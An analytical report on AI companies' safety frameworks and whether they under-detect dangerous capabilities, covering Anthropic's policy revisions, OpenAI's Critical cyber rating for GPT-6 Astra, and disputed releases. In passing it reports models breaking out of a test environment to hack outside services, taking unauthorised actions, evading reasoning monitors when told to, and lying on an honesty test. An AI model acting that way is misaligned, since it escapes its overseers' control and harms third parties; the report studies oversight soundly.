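Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's safety framework, has described the pressure on the company's staff. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic released version 3.0 of the framework, called the Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped an implied promise to pause if the company could not make its models safe enough. Karnofsky (2026) defended the change in a personal post published the same day, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

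### Pressure not to find a crossing

The old policy had two high capability thresholds, one for help with weapons of mass destruction and one for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. People at Anthropic understood that crossing either would oblige the company to protect its models from state-backed hackers. Its leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that a model would cross one within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to build that much security in time without pausing development or slowing it drastically.

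He thought declaring a crossing could therefore be extremely damaging to Anthropic while doing the public little good. He described "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", and similar pressure to say that the company's safeguards were on track. He said he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls.

The policy had worked differently at a lower threshold, for AI that helps novices make chemical or biological weapons. The safeguards for that threshold, called ASL-3, combine filters against misuse with tighter security. Anthropic found that it could build them at a reasonable cost, and it put them in place in May 2025 because it could no longer show that the risk was low. The company was cautious in this case, while the pressure Karnofsky felt concerned thresholds whose safeguards it could not afford. This fits Colliard's theory of bank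 risk models, which predicts that the temptation to understate risk grows with the gain from doing so. But the evidence covers only one company and two types of threshold, and Karnofsky reported feeling pressure, not that it had led to a wrong result.

### How far to trust the account

Karnofsky was in a good position to know. He advised Anthropic on the policy before joining full-time in January 2025 to work mainly on it, and he reported to the executive responsible for carrying it out. He was also a senior employee writing that his own company's risk assessments were under pressure to come out a certain way, which is embarrassing for the company.

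However, he had a reason to emphasise the pressure, because it was one of his arguments for a change he had been pushing for since February 2025. He had also helped METR develop the idea of safety frameworks in 2023, so he had a stake in showing that the old policy's design was at fault, not the whole idea. Anthropic's official announcement does not mention pressure on its risk assessments. The reasons it gives for the change are ambiguous tests, a political climate hostile to regulation, and safeguards that a company would struggle to build alone.

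His view that Anthropic made no unreasonable calls is weaker evidence than his report of the pressure, because he was judging his own and his colleagues' work. A company can also under-detect without making any unreasonable calls. Suppose ten cases are so close that a neutral tester would be equally likely to decide each one either way. A finding of "not crossed" would be defensible in any one of them, but the chance that a neutral tester would reach it in all ten is about 1 in 1,000. Similarly, few of the German banks' low estimates would have looked wrong individually.

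The account covers only Anthropic, and staff at OpenAI or Google DeepMind may feel more pressure or less. But OpenAI's framework creates a comparable incentive at its Critical threshold, since crossing it can halt development.

### The zone of ambiguity

Anthropic uses the phrase "zone of ambiguity" for cases in which tests neither show that a model is dangerous nor rule it out. It gives the example of biology, where its models pass most of the quick tests. The company can therefore no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low, but passing these tests does not show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

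Karnofsky calls this the "grey zone" and expects companies to spend a long time in it. More than nine months after Anthropic introduced the ASL-3 safeguards, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk they addressed was high.

Ambiguous results leave the most room for motive. Suppose that a team estimates the probability that a model has crossed a threshold and declares a crossing if the figure is high enough. A cautious team might require 20% and a lenient one 60%:

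| Probability of a crossing, given the tests | Cautious team | Lenient team |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | Not crossed | Not crossed |
| 40% | Crossed | Not crossed |
| 97% | Crossed | Crossed |

The teams agree about the evidence in every row and reach different findings only in the middle row. A company that wanted to avoid finding a crossing could do what the lenient team does without misreporting any score. If the evidence stays ambiguous for longer than it takes to build the next model, the company could release several models this way before anyone could show it was wrong.

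Anthropic says that it chose caution in such cases and added the safeguards. Its policy encouraged this by requiring staff, from October 2024, to make the case that a model was far enough below each threshold. They often could not do so in the zone of ambiguity. The biology decision is evidence against the idea that companies always resolve doubt in their own favour, though caution was a fairly light burden at that threshold.

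The ambiguity also affected Karnofsky's view of pausing. METR's original proposal let a company continue if reckless rivals did, provided it publicly declared an immediate danger of catastrophe. Karnofsky now thinks this assumed a clear line between safe and dangerous models where none exists. A company that paused when the evidence was ambiguous could not prove that its models were dangerous, and he expects others would see the pause as a false alarm.

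### What version 3 replaced and added

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opens with a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, 2026), an assessment published by the research organisation GovAI, notes that the policy has had an exception since its first version, which allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". The 2024 version had a broader exception, which allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection.

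Version 3 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic plans to keep the ASL-3 safeguards regardless. Protection against state-backed hackers is now one of the industry-wide recommendations, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following on its own. It argues that if one careful company paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

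Some commitments to delay remain. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company will delay a model that crosses its AI-research threshold if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one like it. The delay lasts until Anthropic can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk, or until it loses its lead. It will also delay if every competitor at that level has strong safeguards and its own are worse. Anthropic judges whether either condition applies, so it now has room to reach a convenient answer about its rivals' models instead of its own.

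Anthropic replaced the old promise with a Risk Report, published every three to six months, in which it must say whether it thinks it has crossed any of the thresholds. It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it grades itself. One goal was to become better at finding ways around its own biological and chemical weapons filters than all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early, based on its own comparison.

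External review is the addition that could do most against under-detection, but Anthropic has to commission a full review only if it concludes that a model has crossed the AI-research threshold and if the public report leaves out important information. A company that failed to detect the crossing would therefore avoid the compulsory review. The Long-Term Benefit Trust's power to request a review, added in April 2026, partly closes this gap.

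Neither the reviewing organisation nor the individual reviewers may have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the reviewers may not be related to its staff, live with them or be in a relationship with them. Anthropic still chooses the reviewer, subject to the Trust's approval. This is a better safeguard than the old arrangement in Gujarat but a much weaker one than random assignment. Karnofsky attributes the caution about requiring reviews earlier to the lack of experience with them and to Anthropic's limited ability to respond if a reviewer is unreasonable.

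Anthropic has sought reviews before it had to. METR (2026) reviewed part of the first Risk Report in the spring. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined part of the second for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their work and did neither. It did redact a broader METR assessment published about two weeks later, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to that assessment, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and disclose the redactions, but readers cannot check much of its reasoning.

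### Thresholds that moved

Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. Several revisions since 2023 have changed what counts as a crossing or what must follow one:

| Version | Date | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | October 2024 | A model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own leads to more tests, where it used to trigger stronger safeguards |
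| 2.2 | May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | One threshold for AI research replaces two, at about the level of the higher one |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | The AI-research threshold refers to a doubling of AI progress, not of researchers' productivity |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Anthropic redefines the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |
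| 3.4 | July 2026 | The AI-research threshold excludes a speed-up from AI that only makes up for a slowdown elsewhere |

The February change removed a threshold that Anthropic was close to crossing. A model would have crossed it by fully automating the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. On 10 February, two weeks before the change, Anthropic wrote that its latest model had not crossed the threshold but that a crossing was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out.

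The timing looks suspicious, but there is a reasonable defence. Karnofsky had begun pushing for the rewrite a year earlier. Crossing the lower threshold would have required Anthropic to explain in writing how it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing its own goals, and Anthropic had already voluntarily started publishing reports on that risk. Removing the threshold therefore saved the company little work.

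Anthropic clarified the remaining threshold in its April and July revisions, both times choosing the interpretation that is harder to reach. In its example, AI systems normally become nine times more capable in a year, measured by the computing power and efficiency behind them. Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one, an increase of 9 × 9, or 81 times. Researchers could become twice as productive without coming near that. The July revision covers a case in which progress would have slowed by half without AI, but AI kept it at its usual pace. The threshold would not count as crossed, even though AI had doubled the rate of progress compared with what would otherwise have happened.

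Anthropic reasonably says the threshold should identify the start of runaway self-improvement, which a steady pace is not. The definition also makes the threshold easier to reach, because the company can declare a crossing based on acceleration it expects but has not yet observed. But version 3.4 counts the threshold as met when Anthropic determines that it has been, whereas the 2024 policy asked staff to show that a model was safely below it. The burden of proof now falls on finding that a model has crossed the threshold, which costs the company more than finding that it has not.

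Banks can choose an optimistic risk model and lobby for softer rules, but they cannot rewrite the Basel standards themselves. An AI company can move a threshold in its own policy as its models approach it, and anyone who checks the company only against its current policy will find nothing wrong. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, wrote in a reply to Karnofsky's post that he had repeatedly warned Anthropic staff that the company could not protect its models from state-backed hackers and would probably change the requirement before it had to meet it.

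### Rules that depend on rivals and on the law

OpenAI added a similar exception to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The framework now lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The company also promises to keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

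The clause can make crossing a threshold less burdensome for OpenAI once a careless rival has released something dangerous, which should reduce the temptation to under-detect. It does not change how OpenAI tests its models, but it gives OpenAI a reason to find danger in the rival's model, which it knows much less about than its own. If the rival has under-detected and says its system is below the threshold, OpenAI has to decide whether to believe it.

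California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced AI to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which could limit how far companies loosen their own rules. Anthropic meets such requirements through a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, and describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary, so it can weaken that policy without changing the document it wrote for the law.

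Having two documents is practical because SB 53 defines catastrophic risk with specific thresholds, while Anthropic's policy uses the term for the most extreme harms, such as threats to human existence. A company might also set less ambitious goals if missing one could bring legal trouble. But a model could cross a threshold in one document and not the other, so outsiders have to follow both.

### Whether a cheaper crossing is easier to admit

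Karnofsky argues that it will be easier to be honest in Risk Reports when an unwelcome conclusion no longer brings unreasonable consequences. He writes that under the old policy, staff would constantly have had to argue either that a model was below the thresholds or that the safeguards were good enough.

Williams and Freund reacted negatively at first but came to a similar view. They think Anthropic could have kept its promise and fallen behind, kept it on paper and used the escape clause, or dropped it openly. Using the escape clause would have given Anthropic a reason to argue that its models added little to the danger from other companies' models, even if they added a lot. Dropping the promise openly seemed to them the best of the three options.

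Critics object that the policy has lost its most important part, the binding commitments. Habryka says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company and that he should hold it to the thresholds. He sees the change as a broken promise. Williams and Freund worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They argue that a pause would have been a credible warning because it was costly, and that a long report calling the risk unacceptable but defending the release would attract less attention. Other companies may copy the weaker commitments without the reports. They also write that Anthropic will be "grading its own homework", since it sets the goals, judges its progress and decides what to redact.

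Both sides can be right, because a milder rule may lead a company to find more crossings while doing less about each one. The economic model of a firm that tests itself shows the trade-off. With its made-up numbers, the expected cost to society is 59.6 when the firm detects 40% of crossings and its safeguards then prevent all the harm. Now suppose that a milder rule cuts the firm's cost from 100 to 10, that the firm then detects 90% of crossings, and that its response prevents a share s of the harm. The expected cost becomes

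0.2 × [0.9 × (10 + 430 × (1 − s)) + 0.1 × 430]

This is below 59.6 only if s is more than about 36%. If the milder response prevents less than that, society loses more from weaker safeguards than it gains from better detection.

The comparison also depends on whether Anthropic would have kept its old promise. Karnofsky does not believe that any leading AI company would pause or slow down significantly because of a policy like this. If he is right, the old rule would have prevented much less harm than assumed in the model, and little was lost by dropping it. But a company that was never going to pause also had less reason to fear a rule requiring a pause. The pressure he felt may have come largely from the prospect of publicly crossing a threshold and continuing anyway.

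Events since February give supporters some encouragement. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low" in its second Risk Report, in August 2026. It also disclosed a gap in its misuse filters that it had missed for eleven months (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he had been wrong to be sceptical of these reports, because Anthropic was revealing alarming things it did not have to disclose. He made this conditional on the company not silently leaving out the worst.

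Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that Anthropic stated in a share prospectus on 10 November that it had met its AI-research threshold. Anthropic based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. Supporters of the policy change would have predicted such a statement, because a similar finding could have required a pause under the old policy. But the statement may have had other causes. Five days earlier, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had called it plausible that models from July had already crossed the threshold. Companies selling shares also have a strong legal reason to disclose risks to investors.

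*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November the company's chief executive announced that it had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. The pause is evidence against the critics' fear that Anthropic would always press ahead without its old promise. But it does not replace that promise, because version 3.4 requires a delay only if Anthropic has a clear lead or its competitors all have strong safeguards. Otherwise the company can end the pause whenever it chooses.

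## What AI companies decided when a model neared a threshold

If companies are more tempted to under-detect danger when declaring a threshold crossed would burden them more, they are likely to declare crossings when their safeguards are ready and affordable, and to hesitate when they are not. Company decisions so far allow a rough test of this idea. Anthropic and OpenAI have declared several crossings since May 2025. In three other cases, critics say that OpenAI, Google and xAI avoided their own rules.

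### Biology ratings made as a precaution

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with its ASL-3 safeguards against chemical and biological misuse. The company wrote that it had not yet determined whether the model needed these safeguards, but under its policy, doubt was enough reason to apply them.

The safeguards included automated filters that check the model's inputs and outputs and block dangerous requests about weapons. Anthropic expected these to add only "moderate compute overhead". To make the model harder to steal, the company used more than 100 security controls, such as requiring two people to authorise access and limiting how fast data could leave its systems.

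Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company began work on the safeguards when its newest model was Claude Sonnet 3.7. That model did not need them, but Anthropic expected a later one to. When the tests of Opus 4 were inconclusive, Anthropic had therefore already done much of the work that crossing the threshold would require. It also loosened the security requirements in the same month. If later tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold, Anthropic could remove the safeguards.

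OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT Agent, a system that browses the web and carries out tasks on a computer. The company rated it High for biology as a precaution, without firm evidence that it could help a novice make a weapon, and released it with stronger safeguards. OpenAI later said that it too had prepared, setting out plans in June 2025 for stronger safeguards, more testing and tighter security as its models approached the threshold.

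OpenAI was still cautious about this threshold when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports four tests of whether the model can solve practical problems in biology laboratories. Astra refuses some biology questions, which can make it look less able than it is, so OpenAI also worked out a score that counts each refusal as a correct answer:

| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
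|---|---|---|---|
| Virology problems with images | 31% | 56% | 63% |
| Errors in published lab methods | 54% | 41% | 45% |
| Hands-on knowledge | 80% | 63% | 90% |
| Errors in unpublished lab methods | 36% | 48% | 63% |

Astra passed two of the thresholds on its ordinary scores and three on the adjusted ones. OpenAI used the adjusted scores and rated the model High, although it suspected that two of the three tests had become too easy to be informative. Both choices made it more likely that the model would count as crossing the High threshold. But OpenAI already had safeguards for this threshold, so being cautious was only a small burden.

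OpenAI was less prepared for its Critical threshold in biology and was still working out scenarios and possible safeguards for it. Astra fell short on all four tests for that threshold. Three of the tests were new, and OpenAI described their indicative thresholds as preliminary. It had set them after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts. A company that wanted to avoid finding that a model had crossed the Critical threshold could misuse that much freedom in setting the test thresholds.

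There is little sign that OpenAI did. In the three new tests, it also used a version of the model that it had trained not to refuse. On the one about how well coronaviruses enter cells, the better score was 0.45 against a threshold of 0.75. Astra also fell far short on the two tests that OpenAI was retiring, scoring 0% against a threshold of 30% and 11% against 90%. The 0% is hard to interpret, because the less capable GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.6%, but switching tests does not seem to have changed the finding.

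### The first Critical rating

Astra's cyber abilities caused OpenAI much more trouble. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026, other OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, along with four other services. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. It had concluded this only the night before, after a few days of test results.

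OpenAI paused all internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described this as possibly the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing one of its models because of cyber risk.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and learns from how well it does. On 18 August, OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold, and many tasks involving Astra could not resume until staff had moved them to more secure systems. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitored.

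The evidence that Astra was Critical was strong but not overwhelming. OpenAI's threshold for Critical is the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra took 29 hours to build a working attack on a web browser that lacked some of its normal protections, then another 12 hours to make the attack work on the official version. Astra also took control of a well-protected operating system within 12 hours, starting from an ordinary user's account.

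Irregular, a security company that tested Astra before its release, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On the challenges that Irregular classed as hard, Astra's success rate was 39% and Sol's was 17%, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. But neither model solved any challenge in the most difficult group, and Astra did not break into any fully hardened target in the tests. A company looking for a reason to rate Astra only High could have cited these failures.

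OpenAI instead declared Astra Critical on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026). It had also discounted some of the evidence for that rating. Astra got a perfect score on a public test of exploiting known software flaws, but OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the flaws in training. OpenAI then built a new test from 20 more recent flaws, and Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

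Later evidence supports the rating. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested three OpenAI models on a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. Constantin reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor OpenAI released in November, broke in on all 12 attempts. According to the institute's blog post on the test, GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in every attempt it completed. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says the institute had turned off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results show the models' capabilities rather than what an ordinary customer could do with them.

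OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, two days after declaring it Critical and 27 days after its first warning. At first, only a small group of testers could use its most advanced cyber abilities. The company also added monitoring that can stop a task if the model seems to be doing something unauthorised. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes this monitoring as having a "significant compute cost".

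OpenAI announced the Critical rating and said it considered the safeguards good enough in the same post. That timing fits the idea that companies declare a threshold crossed once their safeguards are ready. But OpenAI made the expensive decision on 7 August, when many of the safeguards were not ready.

Admitting that a model has crossed a threshold also moves the pressure to the next decision, whether the safeguards are adequate. OpenAI's leadership made that decision on the advice of its Safety Advisory Group, using an internal report that the company has published only in summary. Outsiders had some reason for concern, because one safeguard is a monitor that reads Astra's written reasoning, and OpenAI found that the model could sometimes evade its monitors when told to. The company replied that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety restrictions overall.

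In November, OpenAI rated both GPT-6.2 models, Astra and the cheaper Sol, as Critical for cyberattacks. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI also rated Astra, but not Sol, as High for speeding up AI research. Eleven weeks earlier, OpenAI had placed GPT-6 Astra below the High threshold for AI research. That model had scored 78% on a test of fixing real bugs from OpenAI's research, slightly below the score needed.

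By November, OpenAI already had encryption, isolated systems and constant monitoring because of the Critical cyber rating. The additional High rating probably placed little extra burden on the company, which may have made the rating easier to give. But OpenAI may have given it because the new model was better at research.

### Pauses that no threshold required

Anthropic also slowed some of its training in the summer of 2026, because its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests rather than because a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, reports that the company paused the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning for several weeks. The company also stopped outside organisations' cyber tests of its unreleased models until better protections were in place. Nolan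 (2026) noted that one other leading AI company had already revealed a training pause of this kind.

Anthropic had previously argued that it had no immediate need to pause as long as it followed its safety rules, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). After these incidents, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release tests "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present".

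This was probably an honest error. The incidents embarrassed Anthropic and lost it weeks of training, so it had little to gain from missing the problem. A neutral tester might also have missed it.

Anthropic was already devoting substantial resources to safety before the incidents. In April, it stopped all changes to its main reinforcement learning tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of those tasks. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. A company may therefore make large sacrifices for safety without a formal finding of danger, especially when it sees a direct risk to itself.

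OpenAI's pause also began as a response to an incident, because the company had stopped some training after the attack on Hugging Face, before it announced that Astra might be Critical. Some of the cost in August would therefore have arisen without the threshold, so the Critical rating cost OpenAI less than the total.

### Three disputed releases

The Midas Project, a group that tracks whether AI companies keep their safety promises, has accused three companies of breaking or avoiding their own rules. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes the group's findings and the companies' replies. Its author, Gallagher, writes for the group, so the account is not independent of the accuser.

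In February 2026, OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated High for cyberattacks. The Midas Project argues that OpenAI's framework then required safeguards against both misuse and the model taking harmful actions on its own. OpenAI acknowledged in the model's safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the required standard. It said the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require safeguards against a model's own actions only if the model could also work independently for long periods.

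OpenAI also said that it had no robust way to measure that ability. This weakens its defence, because a safeguard may never become compulsory if it depends on a finding the company cannot reliably make. OpenAI could have assumed the model had the ability until it could show otherwise, as Anthropic did with Opus 4. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, concluded that the wording was not ambiguous.

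OpenAI had declared that the threshold had been crossed, so the dispute is about what it had to do next. Under its reading of the rule, it had to do less. Five months later, the attack on Hugging Face by other OpenAI models showed that harmful actions by a model were a practical concern, but it does not settle what the framework meant in February.

Google's case concerns whether it had to test again. On 12 February 2026, it released an updated version of Deep Think, a mode that lets its Gemini 3 model reason for longer. The update scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google promises to run new tests when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

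A Google spokesperson told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the tests of that model still applied. When the group asked again, Google added that its further safety tests had confirmed the update was safe to launch. A week later, the company released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety document. Gallagher takes this as a sign that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along.

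A large improvement on puzzles does not mean that a model has become much better at helping someone make a weapon. Letting the same model reason for longer can also raise its score considerably. But Google's promise covers any material increase in performance, and this one was obvious. If Google did run the extra tests, its main failure was in disclosure. Nobody outside the company can tell whether Deep Think was near a danger threshold or how much crossing one would have cost Google.

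xAI had the clearest rule. In August 2025, it said it would not release a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of whether a model says things it does not believe. A week later, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9% of the time on the test. xAI said the limit did not apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher objects that coding models often act independently, which may increase the risk that they escape human control.

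xAI's defence is weak if its rule contained no exception for coding models. There may be a good reason to use a different honesty test for them, but a company should make that exception before it sees the score. In this case, xAI did not fail to detect anything. The score was above the limit, and the company released the model anyway.

It later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of about 49%. Gallagher calls this an honesty rate, but a result "just below the threshold" must be a rate of lying. A single score does not show that anyone aimed for the limit, and it is only weak evidence that the model was below it. On a test with 1,000 questions, chance alone can easily move a score near 50% by three percentage points in either direction.

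### Whether declarations follow the cost of safeguards

Most of these decisions fit the idea that companies declare crossings when they can afford the safeguards:

| Model and threshold | Safeguards ready and affordable? | Company's decision | Fits the idea? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, biology | Yes | Acted as if crossed | Yes |
| ChatGPT Agent, biology | Mostly | Acted as if crossed | Yes |
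| Grok Code Fast 1, lying | No, the rule barred release | Said the limit did not apply | Yes |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, cyber | Only in part | Declared a crossing but read the duties narrowly | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think, general duty to re-test | Unknown | Relied on earlier tests, then cited new ones | Unclear |
| GPT-6 Astra, cyber | Not in August | Warned of a possible crossing and paused work | No |
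| GPT-6.2 Astra, AI research | Mostly | Declared a crossing | Yes |

Five of the seven decisions fit, but this is weaker support than it seems. An honest company that expects its next model to be dangerous will also prepare safeguards in advance. It will then declare that the model has crossed the threshold at about the time the safeguards are ready, even if their cost does not influence its judgement. The decisions on Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and GPT-6.2 Astra are therefore little evidence of motive.

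Decisions made when adequate safeguards were not in place are more informative. The cases of GPT-5.3-Codex and Grok Code Fast 1 support the idea that incentives lead companies to under-detect danger, while the case of GPT-6 Astra counts against it. Astra's is the best documented of the three, and the evidence was mixed enough that OpenAI could have defended a lower rating. In the other two cases, the companies didn't dispute the test results but avoided the consequences of reaching a threshold by arguing about what their rules meant.

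In February 2026, Anthropic found that its latest model was below the lower AI-research threshold. The cost of extra work also doesn't explain this finding well, because a crossing would have required little. If cost were all that mattered, declaring a crossing would have been the easy choice. Either the model really was below the threshold, or something else discouraged Anthropic from saying it had crossed.

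OpenAI's narrow reading of its rules in February may be consistent with its costly caution in August. The attack on Hugging Face, which happened in between, showed the company how damaging a missed danger could be and so reduced its incentive to miss another. A Critical rating may also have helped OpenAI commercially by advertising Astra's skill to customers who wanted to find flaws in their own software. Nothing OpenAI has published shows how much either consideration mattered.

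None of the declared crossings kept a model off the market for long. Anthropic and OpenAI released every model in the table that they had treated as crossing a threshold, and OpenAI released Astra within four weeks of its first warning. These cases therefore cannot show what a company would do if the safeguards took a year to build, which is close to the situation in which Karnofsky felt the most pressure.

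The public cases are also a poor sample. Companies usually announce a crossing, while a doubtful finding of "not crossed" may get a few lines in a long document or no mention. Suppose companies faced 20 borderline decisions, declared a crossing in five and quietly decided against it in the other 15. Outsiders might see only the five and conclude that the companies were careful. The disputed cases are biased in the other direction, because they come from a group that looks for broken promises.

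More detailed disclosure would help. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies' claims about the risk of losing control of their models are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. Cotra, who works with METR, wants companies and outside investigators to publish much more of the evidence behind their conclusions.

To test whether cost influences ratings, researchers would need a record of every model a company assessed, including those it rated below a threshold. The record would have to show what the company expected crossing the threshold to cost and which safeguards it had ready at the time. The German central bank's loan records made this kind of test possible for banks.

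## What happened when outsiders repeated AI companies' tests

Plosser and Santos could compare American banks' risk estimates because several banks had rated the same loans. The closest equivalent in AI is a test that a company and an outsider have both run on the same model. When their scores differ, the cause is usually how they ran the test or counted the results.

When two testers disagree about what a model can do, the higher score is usually closer to the truth, because a model can easily fail at a task it is able to do but rarely succeeds at one it isn't. The main exceptions are when the model cheated, the test's answers were in its training data, or the testers calculated their scores differently. A disagreement between two banks about a borrower is less informative in this respect, because either bank could be wrong.

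### Three early comparisons

Stein-Perlman's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025) and an earlier post, *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals* (2025), drew attention to three comparisons. The models involved are now several generations old.

Two of the comparisons use RE-Bench, METR's set of seven AI research tasks, each of which takes a human expert several hours. A model scores 0 if it does no better than the poor solution it starts with, and 1 if it matches an expert's solution. In February 2025, Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* reported an average of 0.24 for Claude Sonnet 3.7 on four of the tasks. Stein-Perlman pointed out that METR had already got 0.51 on those tasks from an older model, informally called Sonnet 3.6. The fair comparison is between the two scores for Sonnet 3.6, which were 0.21 from Anthropic and 0.51 from METR.

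Anthropic had modified the tasks, and it warned that its scores were not directly comparable to METR's because the two organizations used different infrastructure. Stein-Perlman found this inadequate and thought Anthropic should have discussed how much of the gap between the scores came from weaker elicitation, but acknowledged not having looked into METR's complicated way of reporting results.

The second comparison suggests that the counting method could account for the whole gap between Anthropic and METR. Google DeepMind first reported a RE-Bench score of about 0.15 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Stein-Perlman, and later recalculated it to allow for repeated attempts. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), updated on 9 May, gives the new score as 0.73, which is almost five times the first score and slightly above the 0.72 that Stein-Perlman cites.

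Google's longer technical report, *Gemini 2.5*, explains the new method, which follows METR's. The model has 32 hours, which it can divide into 43 short runs or 16 longer ones, and only its best run counts. Counting the best run is reasonable when the model can see its score and pick the best result, as a real user could. On one task the model could not see its score, so Google used the average score instead.

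The third comparison concerns CyberSecEval 2, a set of cybersecurity tests that Meta published in 2024. Meta concluded from the low scores that the language models of the time were unlikely to disrupt cyberattacks or defences. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security team Project Zero, objected that Meta had shown each model a whole program and required an answer without letting it reason first. In their own tests, they let models reason, run code and use a debugger, and checked the answers automatically.

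The often-quoted rise from 5% to 100% was on tests of one common type of software flaw, the buffer overflow. The model was OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, not one of Meta's. Meta had given it a score of 0.05, and these are the scores that Glazunov and Brand got:

| | One attempt | Best of 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's method | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| With reasoning and tools | 0.71 | 1.00 |

Extra attempts alone raised scores only a little, and all the added points were for partial solutions. Small changes to the prompt also affected scores. Adding one sentence that told a smaller Google model to find and exploit a flaw raised its score from 0.26 to 0.72.

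Meta does not seem to have misreported anything. When Glazunov and Brand used its method, their score was slightly lower than Meta's on one group of tests and the same on another. But Stein-Perlman notes that Meta later published CyberSecEval 3, which listed the lack of reasoning and tools as a limitation and used the same method anyway. Honest error is a less convincing explanation the second time, because Meta knew about the problem.

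### Whether the higher scores would have mattered

None of the higher scores would have shown that a model had crossed a danger threshold. A score of 0.51 is only about half of what an expert achieves. Meta had little reason to want a low score for OpenAI's model specifically, but it had some interest in low scores for AI models generally because it was releasing its own for anyone to download. Glazunov and Brand thought that AI systems needed substantial progress before they could make much difference to security researchers' daily work.

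Google's 0.73 was below the alert threshold, a warning level that the company sets below the danger threshold. Google had set the alert threshold above human performance because it expected AI to find such short, self-contained tasks especially easy. That reason is plausible, but Google did not publish the threshold's value, so outsiders could not check how close the model had come to it or whether Google had kept it the same after the recount.

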